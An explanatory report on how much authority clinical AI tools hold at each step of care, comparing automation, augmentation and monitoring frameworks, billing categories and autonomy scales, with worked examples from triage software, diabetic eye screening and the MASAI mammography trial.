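# Automation, augmentation and monitoring in clinical AI: who holds authority at each step of care

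## What authority means for clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to do or assist with health care work, such as reading scans, predicting which patients will deteriorate, writing notes and answering patients' questions. Much of it is already routine. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, counted more than 1,200 tools that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared as medical devices, most of them for imaging. A tool's authority is the degree to which it takes over a step of clinical reasoning or action, and this differs between tools.

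A woman with type 2 diabetes has her retinas photographed at her yearly eye check. Software grades the pictures and issues the result, and a specialist audits a sample of results some weeks later. At her next appointment, a program suggests a change of medication, which her doctor weighs against what she has said about side effects before deciding. A month later, another program reviews the doctor's notes on past visits and alerts the doctor to a habit of overlooking kidney tests. Her treatment stays the same, though the doctor's habits may change.

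### The three modes

The eye check is automation, the medication advice is augmentation and the review of notes is monitoring. The three terms, as used here, come from *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026). The paper's Clinical World Model describes care as an interaction among patients, providers (health workers of every kind) and an "ecosystem" of records, devices, services and other expertise. Clinical AI is part of that ecosystem.

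In automation, AI replaces human processing at a given step, and people verify its work "retrospectively rather than performing concurrent cognitive work". In augmentation, people keep "cognitive primacy" and treat the AI's output as one input among others in their reasoning. In monitoring, AI observes reasoning and gives feedback for quality assessment or learning, "without directly influencing current decisions". The line between automation and augmentation therefore depends on when a person thinks about the case, so a step is still automated if a doctor only reads the result a week later.

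The paper describes the three modes as a spectrum, which is a little too neat. Its supplement describes authority as running from full human authority, with no AI input, through augmentation to automation, and leaves out monitoring. That makes sense, because in monitoring the AI takes over none of the current decision, just as when there is no AI. The terms are not standard across medicine. American billing codes sort AI services into "assistive", "augmentative" and "autonomous", using different criteria.

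### Authority, capability and accountability

Capability is what a system can do. Safavi-Naini and colleagues divide it into intelligence (the raw capacity to learn and reason), competency (what an agent can do in a particular domain under adequate conditions) and performance (what it manages under real constraints). None of these determines how much authority a system has. A hospital may limit software to advising doctors even if it grades retinal photographs better than most of them do. It may also give a crude rule complete authority to cancel duplicate blood tests.

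In the paper's account of how an AI agent acts, AI authority in care "is granted, not assumed". (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a record search.) A clinician's reasoning ends in either settling a plan or sharing and collecting information. An AI agent can also make a confirmation request, pausing for approval because its confidence is too low or because the action exceeds its authorised scope. Low confidence is a matter of capability, but the limit on scope is a matter of authority and should stop even a fully confident agent.

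Accountability concerns who answers for the outcome. Safavi-Naini and colleagues want every claim about what an AI system can do to state its mode, which regulators could then also use to identify who is accountable for a mistaken decision. But a doctor can have all of the accountability and very little of the authority, as when a hospital holds the doctor answerable for results that software issued on Monday and the doctor reviewed on Friday. The definitions allow this arrangement, and whether the law follows the declared mode is a separate question.

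A system's declared authority, the mode it is said to work in, can also differ from its actual authority, the mode it works in during everyday use. The paper acknowledges that screen layout, the wording of confidence and the tool's place in the workflow can shift how much authority users experience, whatever the formal label. It therefore recommends that designers present each output in a way that fits its declared mode.

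### Why authority belongs to a step

Many American clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. According to Angus and colleagues, scribes generate notes and bills, and may also suggest diagnoses or treatments for the clinician to verify. A scribe has no single level of authority, because its role differs between these tasks. Writing the note is automation if the software does it alone and the doctor reads it through at the end of the day, but a suggested diagnosis is augmentation if the doctor weighs it with everything else before deciding. Safavi-Naini and colleagues therefore attach authority to the individual claim of competency rather than to the system as a whole.

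Engineers faced a version of this problem with remote underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide control of these vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale of automation became widely influential. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At progressively higher levels, it suggests options, acts if the operator approves, acts unless the operator objects in time, and acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the operator. Research from the same MIT laboratory also distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on a task at the same time, from trading control, where the person hands the task over completely. Augmentation closely resembles sharing control, and automation closely resembles trading it.

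A single number for a whole machine hides differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigned a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying out the action. A system could then rank high on gathering data and low on choosing what to do with them. The Clinical World Model also rates each stage separately, but with more stages (seven) and fewer levels (three). The similarity is in the ideas, as Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite neither of the older works.

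An objection to the older models also applies to the modes assigned to clinical steps. In an exchange with Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. A mode specifies how people are supposed to work with the software, but only observation can show whether they do.

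In full, a claim of competency in the Clinical World Model has eight coordinates. Five describe the clinical situation: the condition, the care phase, the care setting, the health worker's role and the task. The other three describe the AI's part in it: the authority mode, the recipient of the output and the stage of reasoning at which the AI enters. With the lists that the authors adopt, the arithmetic runs as follows:

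- 1,918 conditions × 7 phases × 12 settings × 58 tasks × 86 roles gives about 804 million clinical situations.
- 3 modes × 4 recipients × 7 reasoning stages gives 84 ways for AI to take part.
- The product is about 67.5 billion combinations, many of them clinically meaningless, as the authors concede.

They hold that validation at one of these points provides minimal evidence about performance at another, but the multiplication does not show that. Two neighbouring points may involve nearly the same job, such as one task on one ward for two closely related diagnoses, and only testing can establish how much the evidence from one applies to the other. They cite research in which radiology models lost accuracy on data from outside the place of development. That is evidence about the effect of changing hospitals, but much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the task or recipient.

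The whole scheme is a theoretical proposal, as its authors acknowledge. They write that its practical usefulness will not be clear until someone applies it prospectively to specific AI systems. They leave the performance thresholds for each combination to later work, and they want input from a wider range of stakeholders and adaptation to each country's norms and regulations. They add that their model of the AI agent's reasoning lacks the empirical depth of their models of clinicians and patients. The vocabulary is already useful for describing a step, but calling a step "automation" is not evidence that automation is safe there.

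### Recipients

Provider-facing AI engages the reasoning of a health worker, such as a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or community health worker. An example is an alert in the patient's record that warns of sepsis and suggests treatment. Patient-facing AI engages the patient's reasoning, as when a smartwatch notifies its wearer of an irregular heartbeat. Encounter-facing AI engages the health worker and patient together, by helping them reach a shared decision or by mediating between them. For example, a surgeon and patient could together study a display of the trade-offs between two operations.

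Ecosystem-facing AI interacts with institutional endpoints. An endpoint may hold data, as when an agent writes to a health record. It may supply reasoning, as when an agent requests a consultation from another agent or a panel of specialists, or deliver a service, as when an agent dispatches an ambulance or reports an infectious disease to a public health authority. Insurance is an example already common in the United States. Hospitals use AI to write requests for an insurer's prior approval of treatment, and Angus and colleagues report that insurers are adopting AI to evaluate these requests.

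Safavi-Naini and colleagues define ecosystem endpoints as having no cognitive model of their own, but this fits poorly when the endpoint is a panel of specialists, who do reason. The sensible reading is that the request becomes provider-facing once a specialist opens it. The paper describes encounter-facing and ecosystem-facing AI as areas for future work, and it does not map the reasoning stages onto ecosystem-facing AI.

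AI tools with the same kind of user can differ in authority. Angus and colleagues sort tools by user and purpose into clinical, direct-to-consumer, business operations and hybrid groups. Their clinical group includes both autonomous screening software for diabetic eye disease, which can replace a human reader, and the sepsis alert, which prompts a clinician. Who receives the output still matters, because augmentation presupposes a person with other information to weigh. A doctor has training, the record and the examination. A patient has direct experience of the illness, which no doctor has, but may have little else against which to judge a confident recommendation, so an output that is formally advice can largely determine the decision.

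### Care phases and care settings

The seven care phases run from health through illness to its outcome: at-risk identification, pre-symptomatic detection, diagnostic work-up, treatment planning, post-treatment care, follow-up and coping support. A patient can be in several phases at once. The woman with diabetes is in follow-up for her blood sugar and in pre-symptomatic detection for her eyes. If she becomes short of breath, she also enters diagnostic work-up for that.

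Safavi-Naini and colleagues drew on the location categories of SNOMED CT, a standard clinical terminology, for their twelve care settings, which include community screening, emergency departments, inpatient wards, intensive care units, rehabilitation facilities and the home. An earlier version of the scheme on the project's website, *Clinical Skill-Mix Dimensions*, had twelve locations, ranging from pre-hospital care to the workplace, and split each one by whether resources were limited or rich. The 2026 count uses only the twelve places, so it misses differences in resources between places of the same kind. For example, an emergency department with a cardiologist on call and one without offer very different chances for a person to check an AI system's output.

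### Reasoning stages

The reasoning stages, which the authors call anchoring layers, draw on research into how clinicians think. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive pattern recognition (System I) from slow, deliberate analysis (System II), and the other five stages are organized around these two. In the examples below, the woman with diabetes has come in short of breath.

| Stage | What happens | What an AI system might do |
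|---|---|---|
| Input | Data arrive | Bring up her latest blood results and clinic notes |
| Data processor | Raw data become clinical findings | Turn a year of weight readings into a note of rapid gain |
| Hypothesis | Candidate explanations form | List heart failure, anaemia and pneumonia |
| System I | A familiar pattern stands out | Flag a heart tracing that resembles a heart attack |
| System II | Deliberate analysis tests the candidates | Compare how well each diagnosis fits her test results |
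| Reflection | Someone checks the reasoning and its certainty | Warn that the diagnosis rests on one borderline test |
| Action | The plan takes effect | Enter the order for an ultrasound scan of her heart |

Clinicians do not follow these stages in strict order. They go back when they need a missing fact to test a hypothesis, and an experienced doctor may go straight from recognition to action. AI cannot take part in System I quite as the table suggests, because human intuition works below awareness, while a doctor must consciously read and consider an AI system's output. Even an instant prediction therefore adds to the doctor's mental load.

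The stage at which an error occurs also determines how much of the process it affects. Errors at the input and data-processor stages carry through to every later stage, while an error at the action stage leaves the earlier reasoning intact.

### Three things called monitoring

As an authority mode, monitoring means that AI watches someone's reasoning and comments on it. The word has two other common uses. It can mean AI watching a patient's condition, which is more clearly called patient surveillance, or people or software watching how a deployed AI system behaves, which is supervision of AI. Angus and colleagues use it in both of these senses, for products that detect irregular heart rhythms and for efforts to catch AI models' fabrications.

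Patient surveillance can happen under any authority mode. Software that tracks a ward patient's breathing might summon the emergency team by itself (automation), show a nurse a worsening trend to consider (augmentation), or compare last month's readings with staff decisions and send the staff feedback (monitoring). Older engineering work on teleoperators adds to the confusion because it used "monitoring" to mean a human watching a machine after handing over control, whereas in the authority mode the software checks the decisions people make.

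Safavi-Naini and colleagues themselves switch between senses. They write that, in a system built from several agents, an agent which retrieves laboratory values and clinical notes operates appropriately "in monitoring mode", since later stages can still correct its errors. But those values inform the current decision. Reading the word "directly" in the definition to exclude them, because other stages lie between a retrieved value and a diagnosis, would turn nearly all early-stage work into monitoring. Yet the authors class the continuous acquisition of a heart signal, at the same input stage, as automation. They also warn in their introduction that one misread laboratory value can pass unnoticed through an agent's work and lead to a harmful recommendation.

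The label matters in practice because the authors demand higher performance of automation than of augmentation, and monitoring, which by definition leaves the current decision alone, is likely to be checked even less strictly. Whether someone can correct an error later is worth asking about any step, but it does not determine the mode. By the authors' definitions, the retrieval is augmentation if the doctor also looks in the record, and automation if the doctor relies on what the agent fetched.

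## How to tell which mode a step is in, and which it should have

A contract can describe a program as decision support even though the program decides most cases alone. Labels are unreliable even in research. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, counted 184 trials of systems that adapt as they run or work in a closed loop, measuring and acting repeatedly without waiting for a person. Counting by the "semi-autonomous" stage label found 6, because the free-text labels were inconsistent. The paper treats 184 as the more reliable figure.

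### A test for actual authority

Four questions, asked in order, usually settle the mode of a step:

1. What is the output?
2. What happens if nobody responds to it?
3. Who can stop it, and how long do they have?
4. Does anyone see the cases that the AI does not flag?

The answers should come from logs or from watching people work, because a manual describes only declared authority.

A program's output, which may be a measurement, a finding, a recommendation or a completed action, shows which step of care to assess. A program that measures a tumour may have full authority over the measurement and none over the treatment. The output also helps distinguish monitoring from augmentation. Feedback on a doctor's reasoning is augmentation if it arrives before the doctor signs the prescription, because the doctor can still act on it.

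For most other outputs, the most informative test is what happens if the clinician does nothing. If the doctor ignores the program's suggestion to change medication for the woman with diabetes, and her prescription stays the same, the program is augmenting the doctor's decision. If the clinic changes a setting so that the new prescription goes to the pharmacy after 24 hours unless the doctor objects, the step becomes automation with a veto. The program is no more accurate than before and the screen looks the same, but a doctor who never opens the message has now prescribed a drug. People often describe both arrangements as having a "human in the loop", although they are different levels on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale.

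A veto is only useful if a particular person is on duty at that hour with permission to stop the action, enough information to judge it, and time to do so. A doctor who receives 200 notices in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and reviewers tend to defer to software even when they have longer. The important measure is therefore how often someone actually examines a case before the deadline.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, defines autonomous diagnostic agents partly by the lack of mandatory human review between output and clinical action. It warns that accountability becomes unclear wherever review is missing "by design or by default". The default case is easy to overlook. For example, an advisory system becomes autonomous if a clinic's only doctor leaves and no one else reviews its output before it is acted on.

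The last question is about cases where the software produces nothing for anyone to respond to. For example, software that flags urgent scans leaves the others unmarked, so those scans have no flag for anyone to veto.

### The American billing categories

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American doctors use for billing. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* defines the assistive, augmentative and autonomous categories, and divides the autonomous category into three levels. The panel that edits the codes accepted revised definitions in May 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. The table lists the revised categories beside the modes used in this report.

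| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician does | Mode of the clinical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a derived score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report | Augmentation |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without an independent conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient | Augmentation |
| Autonomous, Level I | A definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Implements or rejects it | Augmentation |
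| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first | Automation, unless someone always reviews it in time |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts by itself | Oversees performance and may intervene | Automation |

The clearest mismatch is at Level I, where the AMA calls software autonomous even though nothing happens until a clinician accepts or rejects its recommendation. In Appendix S, "automatically" describes how the algorithm gets from input to output, so software counts as autonomous if it reaches its conclusion alone. Automation, as an authority mode, depends on what happens to the conclusion afterwards. Both classifications are sensible, and a billing code has to describe the work the software did. But the billing category is misleading if a hospital reads it as a statement about authority.

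AAPC's *CPT® 0741T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System*, a page from an American body for medical coders, describes a "remote autonomous algorithm–based recommendation system" for calculating and adjusting insulin doses. A reader can't tell from this description whether a person approves each dose.

The augmentative category can mislead in the opposite direction. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), which sets out the older wording, gives the example of software that estimates coronary fractional flow reserve, a measure of how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. A cardiologist weighs this estimate with other evidence before choosing a treatment, so the treatment decision is augmented. But if nobody calculates the value independently, the software has automated the measurement.

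Level II depends on how much time there is to veto the action. The revised text requires a "reasonable opportunity" to negate the action but sets no minimum time, so Level II could cover a warning of either one minute or one day.

The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the scheme, and that users most wanted a clearer boundary between assistive and augmentative. That boundary hardly affects who holds authority, since a clinician still makes the decision in both cases.

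Appendix S has no category for monitoring. It requires software outputs to be useful in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and feedback on a doctor's past decisions is not a service to any particular patient. A hospital that uses these billing categories for its own register of AI will have no category for monitoring software.

### What a single number hides

Many clinical scales give each system one level of autonomy, and the numbers mean different things on different scales. Level I is autonomous in Appendix S, but Level 1 is assistive in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report from PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology. PHTI's scale for AI prescribing has four levels, ordered by degree of human oversight, and PHTI places most commercial products at the lowest two.

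*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) provides a more detailed scale, which rates each function of a product separately, from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy within a narrow domain). In a system for planning dental implants, software that outlines the anatomy for a dentist to confirm is at L2. A robot that guides the drill along the approved path is at L3, the first level at which AI acts on the clinical environment.

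Shujaat assesses five dimensions: ability to act, delegated authority, human oversight, the domain in which the system may operate, and the reversibility and impact of failure. When these point to different levels, the highest degree of delegated execution sets the rating, so the single number loses some of the information in the five dimensions. The checklist describes failures as "highly reversible" at L0 and L1 and "potentially irreversible" at L5. But a dentist may extract a healthy tooth after looking at an X-ray that L1 software has wrongly annotated, and the extraction is irreversible. Shujaat accepts that risk does not always rise with autonomy, and presents the framework as a concept that still needs empirical validation.

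*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring autonomy and agency on separate scales. The autonomy scale describes who must approve an action. The agency scale rates how much an AI agent is able to do, including whether anyone can undo its actions. The autonomy levels come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. For example, developers could let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day without supervision, but make an agent with many tools stop and ask before every action.

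Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, recommend reporting four dimensions:

- what the robot can sense, plan or execute
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable

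This is the most useful of these schemes for assigning authority, because its last item directly addresses authority. In one experiment the review describes, a robot stitched pig intestine more consistently than the manual methods used for comparison. A surgeon had selected or confirmed the plan, supervised the stitching and could intervene. The four dimensions would record all of this, but the experiment's label, "task-based autonomy", conveys very little of it.

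That label comes from a second scheme in the same review, which condenses autonomy into four levels. A diagram there shows the level rising as people become less involved and as the robot becomes more competent. Tying the level to the robot's competence confuses capability with authority.

Surgical robotics went through a similar compression earlier. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* recounts that a 2017 technical report on medical equipment described autonomy through four functions: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. Researchers then simplified this into a single six-grade scale. (Monitoring there does not mean the authority mode.)

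These schemes also leave out unflagged cases. Wu and colleagues list AI image pre-screening and triage under "assistant autonomy", where a person must confirm before any consequential action. That description fits the flagged images well enough, but it fits the unflagged ones only if someone looks at them.

### Authority over unflagged cases

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Triage software examines 1,000 scans, 20 of which show disease. It flags 90% of the diseased scans (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the healthy ones unflagged (its specificity).

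| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Unflagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If radiologists read all 933 unflagged scans, the AI has only set the order of work. The order may still matter, because at 200 scans a day the last patient waits until the fifth day. That delay could be harmless for a slow-growing tumour but disastrous for a stroke.

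If nobody reads the 933 unflagged scans, the AI has decided those cases, 2 of them wrongly. Radiologists still read the 67 flagged scans and reach their own conclusions, so for those patients the mode is augmentation. The program is therefore in two modes at the same step, and the marketing claim that it "supports radiologists" is accurate for about 7% of the patients.

Hospitals might choose something in between, such as auditing one unflagged scan in ten. A random sample of 93 has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the 2 diseased scans. Over many months, the audit can estimate how often the software misses disease, but it will help few of the patients whose disease was missed. If the audit happens after the results go out, the step is still automation.

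A hospital can also drift from one arrangement to the other. It may intend to read every scan, fall three weeks behind, and then close the oldest unflagged scans as normal to clear the queue. The AI has then decided those cases, although nobody chose to give it that authority.

Greater accuracy does not change who decides. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that opposes fully autonomous medical AI, cites a sensitivity of 99.9% for ChestLink, a program that screens chest X-rays. With that sensitivity and the same 95% specificity, the software in the example would miss 1 diseased scan in every 50,000 scans, down from 100. The case for leaving unflagged scans unread would be much stronger, but the software would still be making the decision on 931 of every 1,000 scans.

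### Criteria for choosing a mode

Safavi-Naini and colleagues propose three considerations for choosing between automation and augmentation: whether people can make the relevant knowledge explicit, whether the decision is reversible, and whether the task depends on a human relationship. A fourth useful consideration is whether a later step would catch an error.

**Knowledge.** This account favours automation where there are guidelines, protocols and diagnostic criteria, and augmentation where the work relies on tacit expertise. It also suggests that tasks which rely on tacit intuition may be unsuitable for automation "regardless of performance metrics". That fits medical imaging badly, because software can learn to grade retinal photographs from thousands of graded examples without anyone writing down all that an expert sees. Automation is conceivable there because people can check the answers.

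A better criterion is whether someone can check the output against a written rule or a reliable record of what the patient turned out to have. One advantage of written rules is that an auditor can find the rule that failed. The argument about tacit knowledge is strongest where neither check exists. For example, a nurse may sense that a quiet patient is frightened, and it is hard to see what data would show that software had judged this correctly.

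**Reversibility.** Safavi-Naini and colleagues want greater human oversight of irreversible or high-stakes decisions. Some surgery complicates this because machines carry out irreversible steps. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye operations in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, then supervises while the lasers cut a flap and reshape the tissue in a programmed sequence. Orthopaedic robots mill bone in a similar way after a surgeon has validated the plan. Both reach level 4 on a six-level surgical scale.

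Automating an irreversible action can therefore be reasonable, provided that a person has already made the decision that matters. The surgeon's authority lies mainly in the plan. Assigning a single mode to the whole operation would miss this, and so would requiring a person to perform every irreversible act.

Reversibility also depends on timing and practical consequences. A doctor can easily cancel a drug order before the pharmacist dispenses it, but not after the patient has swallowed the tablet. Waiting can be irreversible too, so the comparison has to include the harm from doing nothing. Safavi-Naini and colleagues describe a system that reads a heart patient's wearable sensor and asks a clinician to confirm before it dispatches an ambulance, which they class as an irreversible intervention. An unnecessary ambulance is costly, and another patient may need it. But if the alarm is real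 and the clinician is away from the screen, the patient could die because of the delay. It might be safer to send the ambulance unless someone cancels within a minute, depending on how many false alarms the system produces.

**Relationship.** Where treatment depends on human connection, the authors favour augmentation even if the task could technically be automated. Paperwork depends on it less. The principle is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Wu and colleagues summarise a randomised pilot trial, with 229 surgical patients, of a ward robot that offered education, support and basic triage. Staff wrote its scripts and supervised the escalation of problems. Most patients stayed in the trial, which found no substantial negative effects, but the robot did little to improve their engagement or their view of the care. Because this was a single pilot of a scripted robot, it does not show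 what more capable systems could do.

The criterion is easier to apply to parts of a task than to the whole task. A single phone call may include arranging a biopsy appointment and explaining a cancer diagnosis, but only the explanation gives much reason to require a person.

**Later correction.** A later step can catch an error only if the case reaches it and the person there has information that did not come from the AI and enough time to repair the damage. In the triage example, the 49 false alarms meet all of these conditions, because a radiologist looks at each scan. The 2 missed cases meet none of them if nobody reads unflagged scans. The hospital could lower the threshold for a flag, which would produce more false alarms but fewer misses, so that more of the errors are ones somebody will notice.

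When these criteria conflict, reversibility and later correction deserve the most weight because they determine how much harm an error causes. Whether experts can write down their knowledge has little bearing on that harm.

### Pattern recognition and deliberation

Safavi-Naini and colleagues also propose a more general rule based on how clinicians think. Steps that rely on pattern recognition (System I) suit automation when collecting the training data is feasible. Those that rely on deliberation (System II) require augmentation if they involve unfamiliar cases, trade-offs between values or a patient's preferences, because moral judgment and accountability must remain with people. The rule comes from theories of reasoning, not from trials comparing automation with augmentation.

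The half about pattern recognition leaves out the consequences of the result, and the paper does not apply it strictly. Its heart sensor example assigns augmentation to the agent that sorts an abnormal rhythm by urgency, since the agent's output feeds the clinician's reasoning. Recognising a dangerous rhythm is largely a matter of pattern, but human involvement is attractive because of what may follow from the classification.

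Insulin dosing is the strongest counterexample to the paper's advice about deliberation. Adjusting a patient's insulin takes deliberate analysis, because a doctor has to study the readings, allow for meals and exercise, and weigh the harm of high blood sugar against the danger of low blood sugar. Yet closed-loop insulin pumps use readings from a glucose sensor to adjust delivery every few minutes, without anyone approving each change. The paper's criterion of explicit knowledge would favour automation here, which conflicts with its advice about deliberation.

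The conflict eases once we separate choosing a goal from working out how to reach it, because the second can be automated even when the first should not be. For example, a patient and doctor can agree on a target range for blood sugar and on how much risk of low blood sugar to accept. Adjusting the dose to meet that target is a calculation, and the next glucose reading soon shows how well it worked. No reading can show whether the target suits the patient's life, so people have good reason to keep that choice.

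Some advocates want to go much further. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an August 2026 JAMA article by a group including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that AI alone could do better than physicians who use it. Some of them have obvious commercial interests, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. If doctors make the AI's conclusions worse on average by changing them, augmentation harms patients. *Beyond autonomy* notes that Google's AMIE outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic dialogue, which is some evidence that AI has the necessary ability. But choosing a mode for a particular step requires comparing AI alone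 with a doctor using AI at that step.

The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society take the opposite position. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), their framework makes physicians responsible for integrating evidence, handling uncertainty and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. It does not address the claim about accuracy.

Responsibility does not require augmentation either. A hospital can answer for its decision to automate a step, much as it answers for laboratory machines whose results nobody recalculates. Moral judgment is harder to delegate in this way. A patient with advanced cancer may have to choose between a treatment that offers more time and one that offers a better quality of life, and a more accurate diagnosis will not settle which is right for them. The need for moral judgment is a strong reason to leave the decision with a person, in this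 case the patient, who may or may not want a doctor's help.

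## Screening and diagnosis

Screening involves fewer moral choices of that kind, at least once a person has agreed to take part. It tests people for a disease they have no symptoms of, as when a clinic photographs the retinas of everyone with diabetes. Diagnosis usually begins with someone who feels ill and wants to know why. Software can attempt both, but the case for letting it work alone is much stronger in screening.

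### What makes screening easier to automate

Screening is meant to answer a narrow question, such as whether diabetes has damaged a retina. Most participants are healthy, so much of the work is confirming that nothing is wrong. Researchers can check the software against a reference standard, the best available evidence of who has the disease. A positive result normally leads to another test before any treatment, so someone has a chance to correct a false alarm.

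These advantages have limits. Software that looks only for diabetic damage can correctly report none in an eye with glaucoma, and the patient may go home believing her eyes are healthy. Chest X-rays are harder because a program that reports normal ones by itself, such as ChestLink, has to rule out everything from a tumour to a broken rib. Some people also come to screening with symptoms. A woman may mention a lump when she has her mammogram (a breast X-ray), but software that analyses only the image does not take what she said into account.

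When most people screened are healthy, even poor software can have high overall accuracy. If 6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a program that calls every mammogram normal is right 99.4% of the time but finds no cancers. Sensitivity is therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

The reference standard is weakest for people with negative results. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious lump is cancer, but doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look clear, so researchers have to wait and count the cancers that appear later. A biopsy also can't show whether a small cancer would ever have caused harm, so a program that finds more cancers is not necessarily better for patients.

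The confirmatory test only helps people who get a positive result and turn up for the appointment.

### Diabetic eye screening

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels of the retina) in photographs. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. "Autonomous" means that no doctor reviews the image at the point of care. The program decides which patients need to see a specialist, who makes the final diagnosis.

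The main trial behind the authorisation involved about 900 patients. The program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease and raised a false alarm for about 9 of every 100 without it. An eye specialist can correct the false alarms. The disease can still be detected in the people it missed at their next yearly photograph, which is a reasonable safeguard if they come back, because the disease usually progresses slowly.

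Later results were better. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a national programme in Thailand in which software screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It detected vision-threatening retinopathy with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, similar to the performance of the retina specialists who reread the images. But image quality and the number of specialists available to see referred patients still limit such programmes.

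Accurate screening does little good if patients miss the test or don't see a specialist afterwards. The same review describes the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned young people with diabetes either to AI screening during a diabetes appointment or to education and a conventional referral. Everyone in the AI group completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of the others. The 100% rate is less surprising given that the AI group had the test at an appointment they were already attending, while the others had to make a separate visit. Testing during an existing appointment is still an advantage of automation, since few diabetes clinics have an eye specialist on site.

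Of the young people with abnormal AI results, 64% saw an eye-care provider. The review compares this with 22% in the control group, but that appears to be the same 22% as before. If so, it compares young people who knew something was wrong with young people whom a doctor had only told to get checked. The more useful finding is that over a third of those with an abnormal result did not see a provider.

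*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which AI screened 827 people with diabetes and found 275 who needed a referral. Researchers randomly assigned these patients to receive the AI's result immediately or to receive advice later, after a human had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% in the second, so nearly half of those told immediately still did not go. Because the AI had read everyone's photographs, the trial mainly tested the benefit of faster results, which is one reason AI might help.

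*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The size of the effect varied widely between studies, and four of them also used other methods to encourage attendance. The effect was largest where clinics had switched from referring patients routinely to referring only those with signs of disease. A clinic that automates the reading should also make a particular person responsible for contacting patients who miss the specialist appointment, because a correct positive result does not help a patient who never attends.

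### Which readings AI replaced in the MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Two readings find more cancers than one but take a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden, tested whether AI could make some second readings unnecessary.

In the control group of Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. About a tenth of mammograms received each score.

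| AI risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Human readings | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Yes |

The AI replaced the second reading of about nine mammograms in ten, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Where the AI's marks were available, radiologists first read the image without them. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could do the single readings. They could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests. If the software failed to process a mammogram, two people read it as usual.

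In this trial, the AI decided by itself how many people would look at each mammogram, which is automation, but it only assisted radiologists in deciding whom to recall, which is augmentation. The boundary was less clear for the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI's score therefore set the default, but a radiologist had to examine each case and had something close to a veto.

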